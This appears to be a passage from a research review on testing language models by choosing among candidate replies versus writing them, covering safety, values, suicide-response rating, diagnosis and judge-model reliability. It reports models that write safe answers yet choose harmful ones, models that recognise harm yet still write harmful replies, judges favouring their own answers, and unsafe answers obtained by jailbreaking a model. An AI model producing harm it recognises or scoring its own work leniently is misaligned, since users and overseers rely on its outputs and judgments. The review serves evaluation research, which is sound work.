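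The result reverses when the writing task is strict. West and colleagues asked GPT-4 for texts that met exact conditions, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether a text met such conditions than at writing one that did.

*GuessBench* (2025) shows the same effect of freedom in pictures. In a test of only 100 items, Gemini 2.0 Flash drew acceptable Minecraft-style buildings and objects 80% of the time, but it correctly named existing ones only 40% of the time. The model could draw each item in the simplest way, but it had to name whatever the benchmark contained.

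### Whether a model agrees with itself

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) checks models against their own answers rather than against people. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model asked only to approve its own answers could pass by approving everything, so in the quiz task the researchers had the model write one correct and one misleading answer, then asked it which was correct. The other tasks used similar safeguards, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

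| Agreement with its own answers | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | 95.3% | 89.6% | 79.9% |
| Rewriting in a given style | 94.3% | 92.6% | 74.6% |
| Arithmetic | 75.6% | 67.7% | 53.9% |
| Changing one number to fix a sum | 62.0% | 66.0% | 50.2% |
| Staying in character when a request conflicts with it | 52.0% | 79.6% | 49.0% |

The bottom row is the closest to conversation, and GPT-4 was hardly better than chance there. A low figure could mean either that the model wrote the wrong thing or that it misjudged something it wrote well. A model can also get a high figure without being accurate, if it makes the same mistake when writing and when judging.

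Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B only on cases where its writing and judging had agreed. Agreement rose from 60% to over 90%, and both abilities improved without anyone labelling the right answers. So a model's writing and judging can sometimes disagree and still agree often enough for each to help train the other.

The problem persists in newer models. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure, which requires a model's scores as a writer to rise and fall with its scores as a judge across all the candidate answers. It found a large gap, which its training method narrowed by 31.8% on average. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, found that across model families the better answerer wasn't always the better judge. For example, OpenAI's o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at judging answers.

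A perfect match between the two sets of scores isn't a sensible goal, however. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* points out that a judge should rate "heart attack" and a rarer name for it equally highly, while a writer should use the common name more often. A judge can also give full marks to a hundred different replies to Maya, but a writer can give them an average probability of at most 1% each, because its probabilities have to add up to 1.

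## What does the format miss when safety, values or care are at stake?

A gap between how well a chatbot selects replies and how well it writes them matters more when a bad reply could hurt someone. A developer who treats a high selection score as proof of safe writing may release a chatbot that recognises a dangerous reply on a list but still writes one. A low score can also mislead, if the chatbot writes safe replies but handles the multiple-choice format badly.

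### Safe when writing, unsafe when choosing

*Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 chat models on the same safety questions in two forms. In the open form, the model wrote an answer and GPT-4 judged whether it contained anything harmful. In the choice form, the model had to pick the better of two finished answers. For a request to insult millennials, the safe answer declines to discriminate by age and the unsafe one calls them lazy and entitled. The researchers got the safe answers from well-behaved models such as GPT-3.5 and the unsafe ones by tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, then checked and edited both by hand.

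| Model | Safe when writing | Safe when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 96% |
| Claude | 99% | 85% |
| Qwen-14B | 99% | 69% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 100% | 45% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 97% | 20% |
| MOSS | 95% | 11% |
| Average of all 14 | 95% | 51% |

Every model Wang and colleagues tested was worse at choosing safe answers than at writing them. They call this pattern fake alignment, and argue that the weaker models have memorised what a refusal sounds like without learning what makes an answer harmful. In PrefEval, by contrast, models often picked the right option but wrote replies that ignored the user's preference.

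Letter bias or guessing could also explain some of the failures. A model passed an item only if it chose the safe answer in both orders. A model that always answered A would score zero, whatever its values, and one that guessed at random would pass 25% of items. MOSS, Baichuan2-7B and ChatGLM2-6B all scored below 25%, so they may have favored either the harmful answers or a particular letter. Counting how often each model picked the harmful answer in both orders would help distinguish these explanations.

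To rule out the possibility that the models were just bad at multiple choice, Wang and colleagues also tested them on 100 school science questions, with and without answer options. The models averaged 76% with options and 82% without, so they could handle multiple choice to some extent. But the paper mentions swapping the options' positions only for the safety questions, so the science test may have been easier for a model that tends to pick the same letter.

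The instructions may have added to the problem, because they asked for the "better" answer, not the safer one, and a model could take "better" to mean more helpful. In a second version, the model first judged whether each option was safe and then chose the safer one. Baichuan2-7B rose from 20% to 47%, while MOSS stayed at about 10% and GPT-3.5 fell from 96% to 84%. This version changed the wording and also added a reasoning step, so it's unclear which of the two helped Baichuan2-7B.

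Two training experiments support different explanations for the low scores on the choice test. After the researchers trained MOSS and ChatGLM2-6B on the safe answers to the open questions, both models scored 100% at writing answers, but at choosing them ChatGLM2-6B gained only 12 points and MOSS lost four. A perfect written score can evidently come from memorised answers, which supports the researchers' explanation. But when ChatGLM2-6B was trained on two-option versions of about 900 other safety questions, the share of items it passed in both forms rose by 69 points. Because it improved so much from so little training, it may mainly have needed practice with the format. Both explanations probably account for part of the low scores, and a failure on the choice test alone is weak evidence of bad values.

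In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some models that refuse a harmful request will still pick a harmful option when every option listed is harmful, and that adding a refusal option often removes most of the effect.

Other studies find the opposite gap, where models recognise harm but don't act on it. *SDGO* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B identified every harmful request in an adversarial test but resisted only 21% of them when writing. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models recognised a harm and gave guidance anyway in from 4% of cases for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. A developer therefore can't assume that a safety score in one format sets a minimum for the other, or that the gap is the same for every kind of harm.

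### Opinions from a forced choice

Tests of political and moral values usually have no reply marked as correct. The tester treats the model's choice as its opinion, so anything else that affects the choice distorts the result.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied a popular questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave it to language models used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues listed the options without insisting on one, even the most compliant of ten models gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements, and two versions of GPT-4 never gave one. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid answer, 63 argued both sides.

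The researchers then compared forced choices with free text from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They asked for texts such as a blog post or an opinion piece about each statement, and had GPT-4 classify the position each text took. Each format used ten versions of the prompt. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when choosing and mostly disagreed when writing, and no statement showed the reverse.

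The changes made both models look more right-wing and more libertarian in their writing. But a shift that always runs from agreement to disagreement may have little to do with politics. If a model tends to agree when it picks from a list, or to disagree when it writes an essay, its apparent ideology will depend on which way each statement is worded. Pairing every statement with its opposite would test this.

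The written answers weren't a reliable standard either. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across versions of the writing prompt on 13 statements, compared with 23 for multiple choice, and Mistral did so on 10, compared with 14. The writing prompts, like the multiple-choice ones, also told the models to take a clear stance, so neither format measured what the models would say without that instruction. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing opinions in the setting where they would matter and limiting any conclusion to that setting.

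### When "yes" doesn't mean yes

A tester can also misread a model's judgment by looking only at the first word of its answer. An English speaker who disagrees may answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". In Japanese, "hai", usually translated as "yes", can confirm that the speaker does not agree.

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, up to 105 short moral stories in each of six languages and collected 1.1 million replies. Some questions were plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and others negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). When a reply had to begin with yes or no, a fixed rule converted the first word into a verdict, and a judge model separately read the whole sentence.

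Among replies with a clear verdict, the two readings conflicted in 3% after plain questions and 31% after negative ones. For replies to the negative questions, the typical correlation between the two readings across the stories was only 0.67. But the full sentences had a correlation of 0.94 with the sentences the models wrote when they could begin in any way. The models' judgments had hardly changed, but the fixed rule misclassified many of them.

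Letters worked much better, with a correlation of 0.92 with free sentences. Each letter stood for a complete statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did", and the researchers balanced the wording and the order. So the study is evidence against scoring a bare "yes" after a negative question, but it supports fixed choices when the tester spells out what each one means.

Much of the 0.92 correlation, however, comes from clear cases, since all the models condemn the worst stories and accept the harmless ones. The comparison also leaves out replies without a clear verdict. Models gave a clear verdict 85% of the time when writing freely and 99% of the time when choosing a letter, so the letter format made some undecided models look decided.

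Even plain questions produced biased results, because the models tended to answer "no". This bias averaged 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that level, a model evenly split on a story would call the act wrong 39% of the time when asked if it was wrong, and 61% when asked if it was right. Averaging the results of both questions cancels the bias.

### Rating a reply to someone at risk

The Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, a test used in training mental health workers, resembles response selection. It has 24 remarks from imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies. Test takers rate every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the sum of the differences between their ratings and those of suicide-prevention experts, so lower is better, and the best possible score is about 13.

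In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave the test to three models in 2024 and compared them with people from earlier studies.

| Who rated the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| US counsellors after training | 41.0 |
| US doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 |
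| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| US counsellors before training | 54.7 |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

Claude did better than any of the human groups, and GPT-4o did about as well as the doctoral students, but all three models were too lenient. GPT-4o rated 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did, and its ratings averaged 0.86 points above theirs across the whole test. That adds up to about 42 points, nearly all of its score.

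A model can rank the two replies correctly and still rate the harmful one too highly, and a test in which it only picks the better reply would miss this. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.93 with the experts', so it would probably have done very well on such a test.

McBain and colleagues warn that judging replies isn't the same as talking to someone in distress. Several of the same researchers later studied what chatbots write. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times each through the public website and 100 times each through the developer interface. Clinicians had graded the questions by how risky it would be to answer them directly.

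For the riskiest questions, the chatbots answered directly 25% of the time through the developer interface and 5% of the time on the public sites. For questions one risk level lower, they did so 80% and 48% of the time. A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful, since advice to call a crisis line counts as direct when the user has asked for advice. But the difference between the interface and the sites shows that what a user reads also depends on safeguards outside the model, which a selection test run through the developer interface doesn't measure.

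These results can't show whether the models that rate replies well also write good ones, because the two studies used different models, questions and measures. The studies do cover different risks. In *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025), which covers another, psychologists read AI-written replies to 200 online posts about suicidal thoughts and often found the replies impersonal. When a post mentioned an earlier attempt, the reply didn't always move from supportive listening to immediate help. A rating test can't reveal such an omission in a model's own writing, because it supplies the replies.

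### Diagnosis without a list

Medical tests show the effect of the answer options more clearly. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,000 written cases, mostly from US medical licensing exam questions, and varied two things separately. The model either read the whole case or interviewed a simulated patient, a program that answered from the case notes in everyday language. It then either chose from four diagnoses or named one itself.

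Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, repeated the method with GPT-4o on 218 neurosurgery questions. They added a version in which the model could also request examination findings and test results.

| Model and setting | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4, interview | 62.7% | 26.4% |
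| GPT-4o, neurosurgery, full case | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o, neurosurgery, interview | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o, neurosurgery, interview and records | 67.4% | 61.8% |

GPT-4's accuracy on full cases fell 33 points without the answer options, and guessing explains only about six of those points. Three weaker models in the same study also lost accuracy from each change.

GPT-4 scored 19 points lower when it had to interview the patient, even with the answer options still provided. Johri and colleagues condensed each interview into a single paragraph, which recovered four of those points. The other 15 were presumably lost because the interviews missed some details in the full case.

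The neurosurgery results suggest that options help most when information is missing. In interviews without records, GPT-4o scored 60.9% with options and 30.3% without. To score 60.9% by guessing whenever it didn't know the answer, it would need to know 48% of the answers, well above 30.3%. When it could request records, the same calculation gives 57%, slightly below its score without options. A list of four diseases may help the model decide what to ask about, or let it settle for the least unlikely one. Its interviews were also shorter with options, averaging 17 messages instead of 24. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025), a test about white lies, asks questions both with and without options because a list can guide a model's reasoning.

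The options also hid a difference between GPT-4o and doctors. Ten neurosurgery residents did about as well as the model when both had options. In interviews without options, the residents got 70% right and GPT-4o got 28%. Each resident answered only eight questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it was too large to be due to chance.

Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o would score higher. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams as a poor reflection of clinical practice. Scores that high also make it hard to tell good models apart.

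### The case for fixed candidates

The simplest argument for keeping the format is that it takes less computing. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same political questionnaire as Röttger and colleagues, and acknowledges that fixed answers lose much of what a model might say. But the study needed millions of responses, and generating a longer answer for each would have taken too much computing. Fixed answers are reasonable for comparing the same model under many conditions, as long as readers don't assume they show what the model would tell a user.

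Another argument for tests written in advance is that they can include as many dangerous situations as the tester wants, while such situations are rare in real conversations. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes it. A judge model flagged 800 conversations, or 4%, for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's separate safety filter had missed, and the researchers counted three in which a user mentioned self-harm and got no crisis resources. At that rate, a tester who read 1,000 random conversations would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one. The true rate may be higher, because clinicians didn't read the conversations the judge model hadn't flagged.

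This advantage comes from choosing the contexts, however, and a tester can do that without supplying candidates. Cantor and colleagues wrote their 30 questions in advance and let the chatbots answer freely. They then had to classify 30,000 replies, and used a small language model to do so after checking it against human classifications of 300 of them.

Fixed candidates let a tester show every model the same harmful reply, including one that the model would almost never write. This is especially useful for testing a model whose job is to screen another chatbot's replies or score them during training, because recognising harmful replies is the task itself. The ratings in the suicide inventory measure that ability directly. Even for these models, the tester should ask for a rating or a verdict on each reply instead of a choice between two.

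Prepared cases also leave out ways of speaking that the tester didn't think of. One Ash user had agreed on a private code in which colours stood for how close they were to hurting themselves. When the user later mentioned only the colours, the safety filter missed the warning, but the chatbot recognised it from the earlier conversation and offered crisis resources.

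## Is grading free text more reliable, and can the two be combined?

With free generation, a model can offer Maya a sofa, a lift or a phone call, and all three can pass. But the people or judge models that grade the replies also make mistakes, so free generation is the better test only if those mistakes distort scores less than bad distractors and shortcuts do in multiple choice.

### How far graders agree

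A human grader reads the conversation and the reply, then gives a score, a yes-or-no verdict or a preference between two replies. A judge model gets the same material in a prompt, sometimes with a list of criteria or a reference answer. Since a reply has no single correct grade, researchers check graders by comparing them with one another. Some agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

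Two graders who each accept 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 84% of the time, κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Krippendorff's α is a similar measure that also handles ordered scores and more than two graders.

People often disagree when they grade conversation. *GrowLoop* (2026) reports that a panel of experts was unanimous on only about half of the replies it rated. One grader may find a brief reply cold, while another thinks it respects the user's privacy. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three people compared pairs of replies and agreed on the better one 58% of the time. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) collected ratings of dialogues with recommendation systems, and *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had experts rate conversations for conflict resolution and project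 management.

Other studies compared judge models with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, partly on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with expert preferences. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) graded assistants that use online tools to handle a vague request and two follow-ups. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) graded spoken assistants against criteria written for each conversation.

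| What the graders judged | Who the study compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two replies (*AttuneBench*) | Person with person | κ −0.02 to 0.23 |
| Better of two answers (Norman and colleagues) | Judge with expert | κ 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Quality of a dialogue (*Personalization and Evaluation*) | Person with person | α 0.44 |
| Skills shown in a conversation (*Durable Skills*) | Expert with expert | κ 0.45 to 0.64 |
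| Quality of a dialogue (Gholami and colleagues) | Judge with person | κ 0.53 |
| Whether the assistant met the request (Gholami and colleagues) | Judge with person | κ 0.68 |
| Written criteria (*Audio MultiChallenge*) | Judge with person | κ 0.77 to 0.87 |

The rows use different material and measures, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, graders agree most when they check something specific and least when they choose the reply they prefer. *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, found the same pattern among human graders, who agreed closely on whether the assistant used the right honorifics but less on how well it handled clarifications.

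The best judges in Norman and colleagues' study reached a κ of 0.84 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels mark objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge that predicts preferences fairly well may still be poor at spotting errors.

Norman and colleagues also warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a κ of only about 0.48, which they attribute to chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70 if each side wins half the time. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ presumably includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges naming a winner where people saw none.

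Graders can agree on a criterion that doesn't measure what the tester cares about. Gholami and colleagues ranked nine models by dialogue quality and by how often they met the user's request, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first on quality but second to last on meeting requests. It made few, coherent tool calls, which earned credit under the quality criteria whether or not the user got an answer.

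### Is a judge as good as a person?

Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with the median or majority of several people's ratings, then compare that with how well the people agree with one another. This favours the judge, because pooling ratings cancels out some individual mistakes. Suppose three people and a judge each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, independently. Two of the people will agree 68% of the time, but the judge will agree with their majority 74% of the time, so it looks better than a person even though it is equally accurate.

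He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this by comparing each person with the median of the others. They reanalysed human ratings of code summaries, code readability and the notes programmers attach to changes. On all three, the best judge from the original study scored below the matched human baseline overall. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 as the judge did not consistently improve the results.

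Choosing items because people disagreed on them automatically lowers the human score, so the fact that automated judges sometimes seemed to beat people on the most disputed items doesn't by itself show that the judges were better. On code summaries, a held-out person put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage. These results come from software texts, so the size of the gap may differ for conversation, but a matched human baseline is still needed there.

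### A judge's own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, asked eight models to answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was 0.53 to 0.62 places. Hiding the names does little to prevent this bias. On 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown.

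Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers is uncertainty, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. When they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model, the judge often voted for that one too. Across reproductions of four earlier experiments, such uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Most of the models were older, however, and among Qwen2.5 models on one set of open-ended requests, the remaining preference grew from 5 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 points at 32 billion.

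Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for the strongest bias that Ansari and colleagues found. A judge ranking eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, but from the reported figures, GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own at about 1.7, while the other judges placed the same answers at about 4.7. Random ranking could explain the small bias of Qwen3.8-27B, whose answers were the weakest and would rank higher if ordered at random. The physicians' review was incomplete, so it isn't known how often GPT-5.6 Sol was right and the other judges wrong.

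Researchers also disagree about whether longer reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that it did, but Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence for this once they controlled for uncertainty. It is safer to use judges from several model families and leave out any family being tested.

### Length, order and cost

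The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. For Ansari and colleagues' medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, but longer answers may also be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from completeness by testing padded answers and cut-off ones. All five judges rightly preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one. Three also preferred padded answers, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges. A tester should therefore check the particular judge being used, for instance by adding a few sentences with no new information to replies and grading them again.

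The order of the replies also affects the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner. Depending on the judge, 24% to 53% of the verdicts changed when the order was reversed. The summaries in some of those pairs were probably about equally good, which is a reason to let the judge answer "equal".

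To detect this bias, the tester has to ask the question with the replies in both orders. Repeating it in the same order isn't enough, because a judge that always picks the first reply will be perfectly consistent. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a repeat reliability above 0.95, yet their shares of wins for the first reply were 19 and 12.5 points away from an even split.

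Judge models are far cheaper than people. In April 2026, the 21 judges cost between $0.15 and $5.00 per million tokens of input. At those prices, judging 10,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each would cost $3 to $100 for the input, plus a little for the verdicts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, people needed about a minute to grade each answer on one benchmark, even with a reference answer. At that speed, grading 10,000 answers would take nearly 170 hours.

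### Formats between choosing and writing

A tester can show the model one candidate at a time and ask whether it suits the conversation. The model then can't look for the odd one out, and it can accept two good replies. But it has to decide what is good enough. This may be part of why models usually scored closer to chance on RealPref's true-or-false questions than on its four-option ones. If an item counts as correct only when the model accepts the gold reply and rejects three distractors, random guessing scores about 6%.

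Another option is to add "none of these" to the list and remove the gold reply from some items. Chandak and colleagues argue in their answer-matching paper that this essentially turns the task into judging each candidate separately. That seems too strong, since the model still gets the candidates side by side and can pick the one that stands out.

"None of these" also makes acceptable distractors more harmful. If the sofa offer is removed from Maya's list, "Oh no, that's awful" becomes a good choice, so an answer key that marks "none of these" as correct is wrong. If "none of these" is correct on a fifth of the items, a model that never chooses it can't score above 80%, and one that always chooses it gets 20%. The tester should report accuracy separately for lists with and without a gold reply.

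Chandak and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B's answers to difficult mathematics problems to compare answer matching, in which a model checks a written answer against a reference, with other methods. A rule-based program determined which written answers were correct. Scott's π, which corrects for chance as κ does, measures how well each method agreed with that program.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching to a reference, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
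| Matching to a reference, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference, DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 |
| Model judges one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Model chooses from all options | 0.26 |
| Most probable option (likelihood) | 0.07 |

Giving the grader a reference answer helped more than using a larger model. The small matcher only had to check whether each answer was equivalent to the reference, while the much larger judge had to determine whether each answer was correct without one.

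The last three rows are at a disadvantage because the model answers again in a different format instead of having its written answer graded. If it solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next, π falls even when the options are sound. But in 85% of the mismatches for ordinary multiple choice, the model chose correctly after writing a wrong answer, and chance variation alone wouldn't produce such an imbalance.

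Judging one option at a time gave about the right overall accuracy, 50% compared with 52% for matching. But its π of 0.43 shows that it often credited the model on the wrong problems, so a correct average can hide many errors on individual items.

Chandak and colleagues also compared automatic grading with human grading on written answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult exam questions. Recent matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference answer accepted too many wrong answers, and these made up over 80% of the strongest judges' errors. Several models changed rank when matching replaced multiple choice. Matching cost no more than multiple choice overall, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

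These results apply to questions with one correct answer, which may be worded in different ways. The researchers removed all other questions, which cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. They didn't test whether a model could get the matcher to accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

Most conversations would fail that filter. "I'll come and drive you home" is a good reply to Maya, but it doesn't mean the same as "Come to mine", so a correct matcher would reject it. Chandak and colleagues suggest using judges with written criteria for tasks that don't suit matching. For Maya, the criteria might be that the reply offers practical help and doesn't send her to a hotel. Matching is still useful when the reply has to contain a particular fact, such as the user's allergy.

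### A worked design

Suppose a tester wants to compare assistants on everyday problems, using 1,000 real conversations with four candidate replies each. The gold reply is the one the other person wrote. For each conversation, the tester collects 15 possible distractors from the same source, so that style doesn't reveal the answer. Some come from conversations on the same topic, and others share content words with the gold reply.

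Three people read the 16 replies one at a time, without knowing which is the gold reply, and mark whether each would suit the conversation. The tester replaces the conversation if at least two people reject the gold reply, and removes a distractor if anyone accepts it. This takes 48,000 judgments, or about 133 hours at ten seconds each.

A distractor should be removed if even one reader accepts it. Suppose 12% of the distractors are acceptable, as in the Douban corpus, and each of three readers independently misses 30% of those. A majority vote would leave in 22% of the acceptable ones, while the stricter rule would leave in less than 3%. By the earlier formula, the ceiling for a perfect judge would be 83% without screening, 96% with a majority vote and 99% with the stricter rule. The stricter rule also removes some borderline replies that don't really fit, which makes the test a little easier.

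The tester draws three separate sets of three from the remaining distractors, because a single draw can change how models rank. The tester then presents each set with the gold reply in four orders, so that the gold reply appears once in each position. That makes 12,000 questions per model. If each question is 1,000 tokens long, the input would cost between $1.80 and $60 at the prices above.

The tester chooses the scoring rule before seeing any results and publishes it with the prompt, the number of candidates (four) and the chance level (25%). Option-letter and likelihood scores belong in separate columns.

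The next step is the context-free baseline, which measures how often a model picks the right response without seeing the conversation. Prompting alone can miss cues that the model would learn through training. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 23% from the options alone when prompted and 41% after training on such lists. The tester should therefore also train a small model on half of the lists, with the conversations hidden, and test it on the other half. If it scores well above 25%, the tester should replace the distractors.

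People who took no part in the screening then answer 200 of the items in the same format as the models. Their score shows how many items are still ambiguous.

For the free-generation check, each assistant writes replies to 200 of the conversations without seeing the candidate replies. Three people mark these replies, mixed with the human replies and with no names attached, using the same question as in the screening.

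If a model scores p on n items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 70% on 1,000 items, this is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The 12,000 answers don't make the margin much smaller, because they come from only 1,000 conversations. With invented scores, the report for one assistant might look like this:

| Measurement | Conversations | Result |
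|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, four candidates, option letters | 1,000 | 70% ± 2.8 |
| Lowest and highest of the three draws | 1,000 | 68% and 72% |
| Trained baseline without the conversation | 500 | 30% ± 4.0 |
| People | 200 | 91% ± 4.0 |
| Own replies that people accepted | 200 | 60% ± 6.8 |

Comparing two assistants on the same items requires a different calculation, because only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. Suppose we take one answer from each of 1,000 conversations, and only the first assistant is right on 90 items and only the second on 60. The first leads by 3 points, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(150 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000, or 2.4 points. The lead is statistically significant even though the margins around the two separate scores overlap.

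The sample of 200 written replies is too small to separate assistants this close. A judge model can grade replies to all 1,000 conversations, and the tester can use the 200 human verdicts to estimate how often it errs. If the judge accepts 95% of the replies that people accepted, 25% of those they rejected, and 67% of all the replies, the corrected share of good ones is (0.67 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25), or 60%. The tester should measure the judge's errors separately for each assistant, because a judge that is more lenient towards one of them would otherwise distort the ranking. The corrected figure has a wider margin of error than 1,000 human verdicts would give, because the error rates are estimated from only 200 replies.
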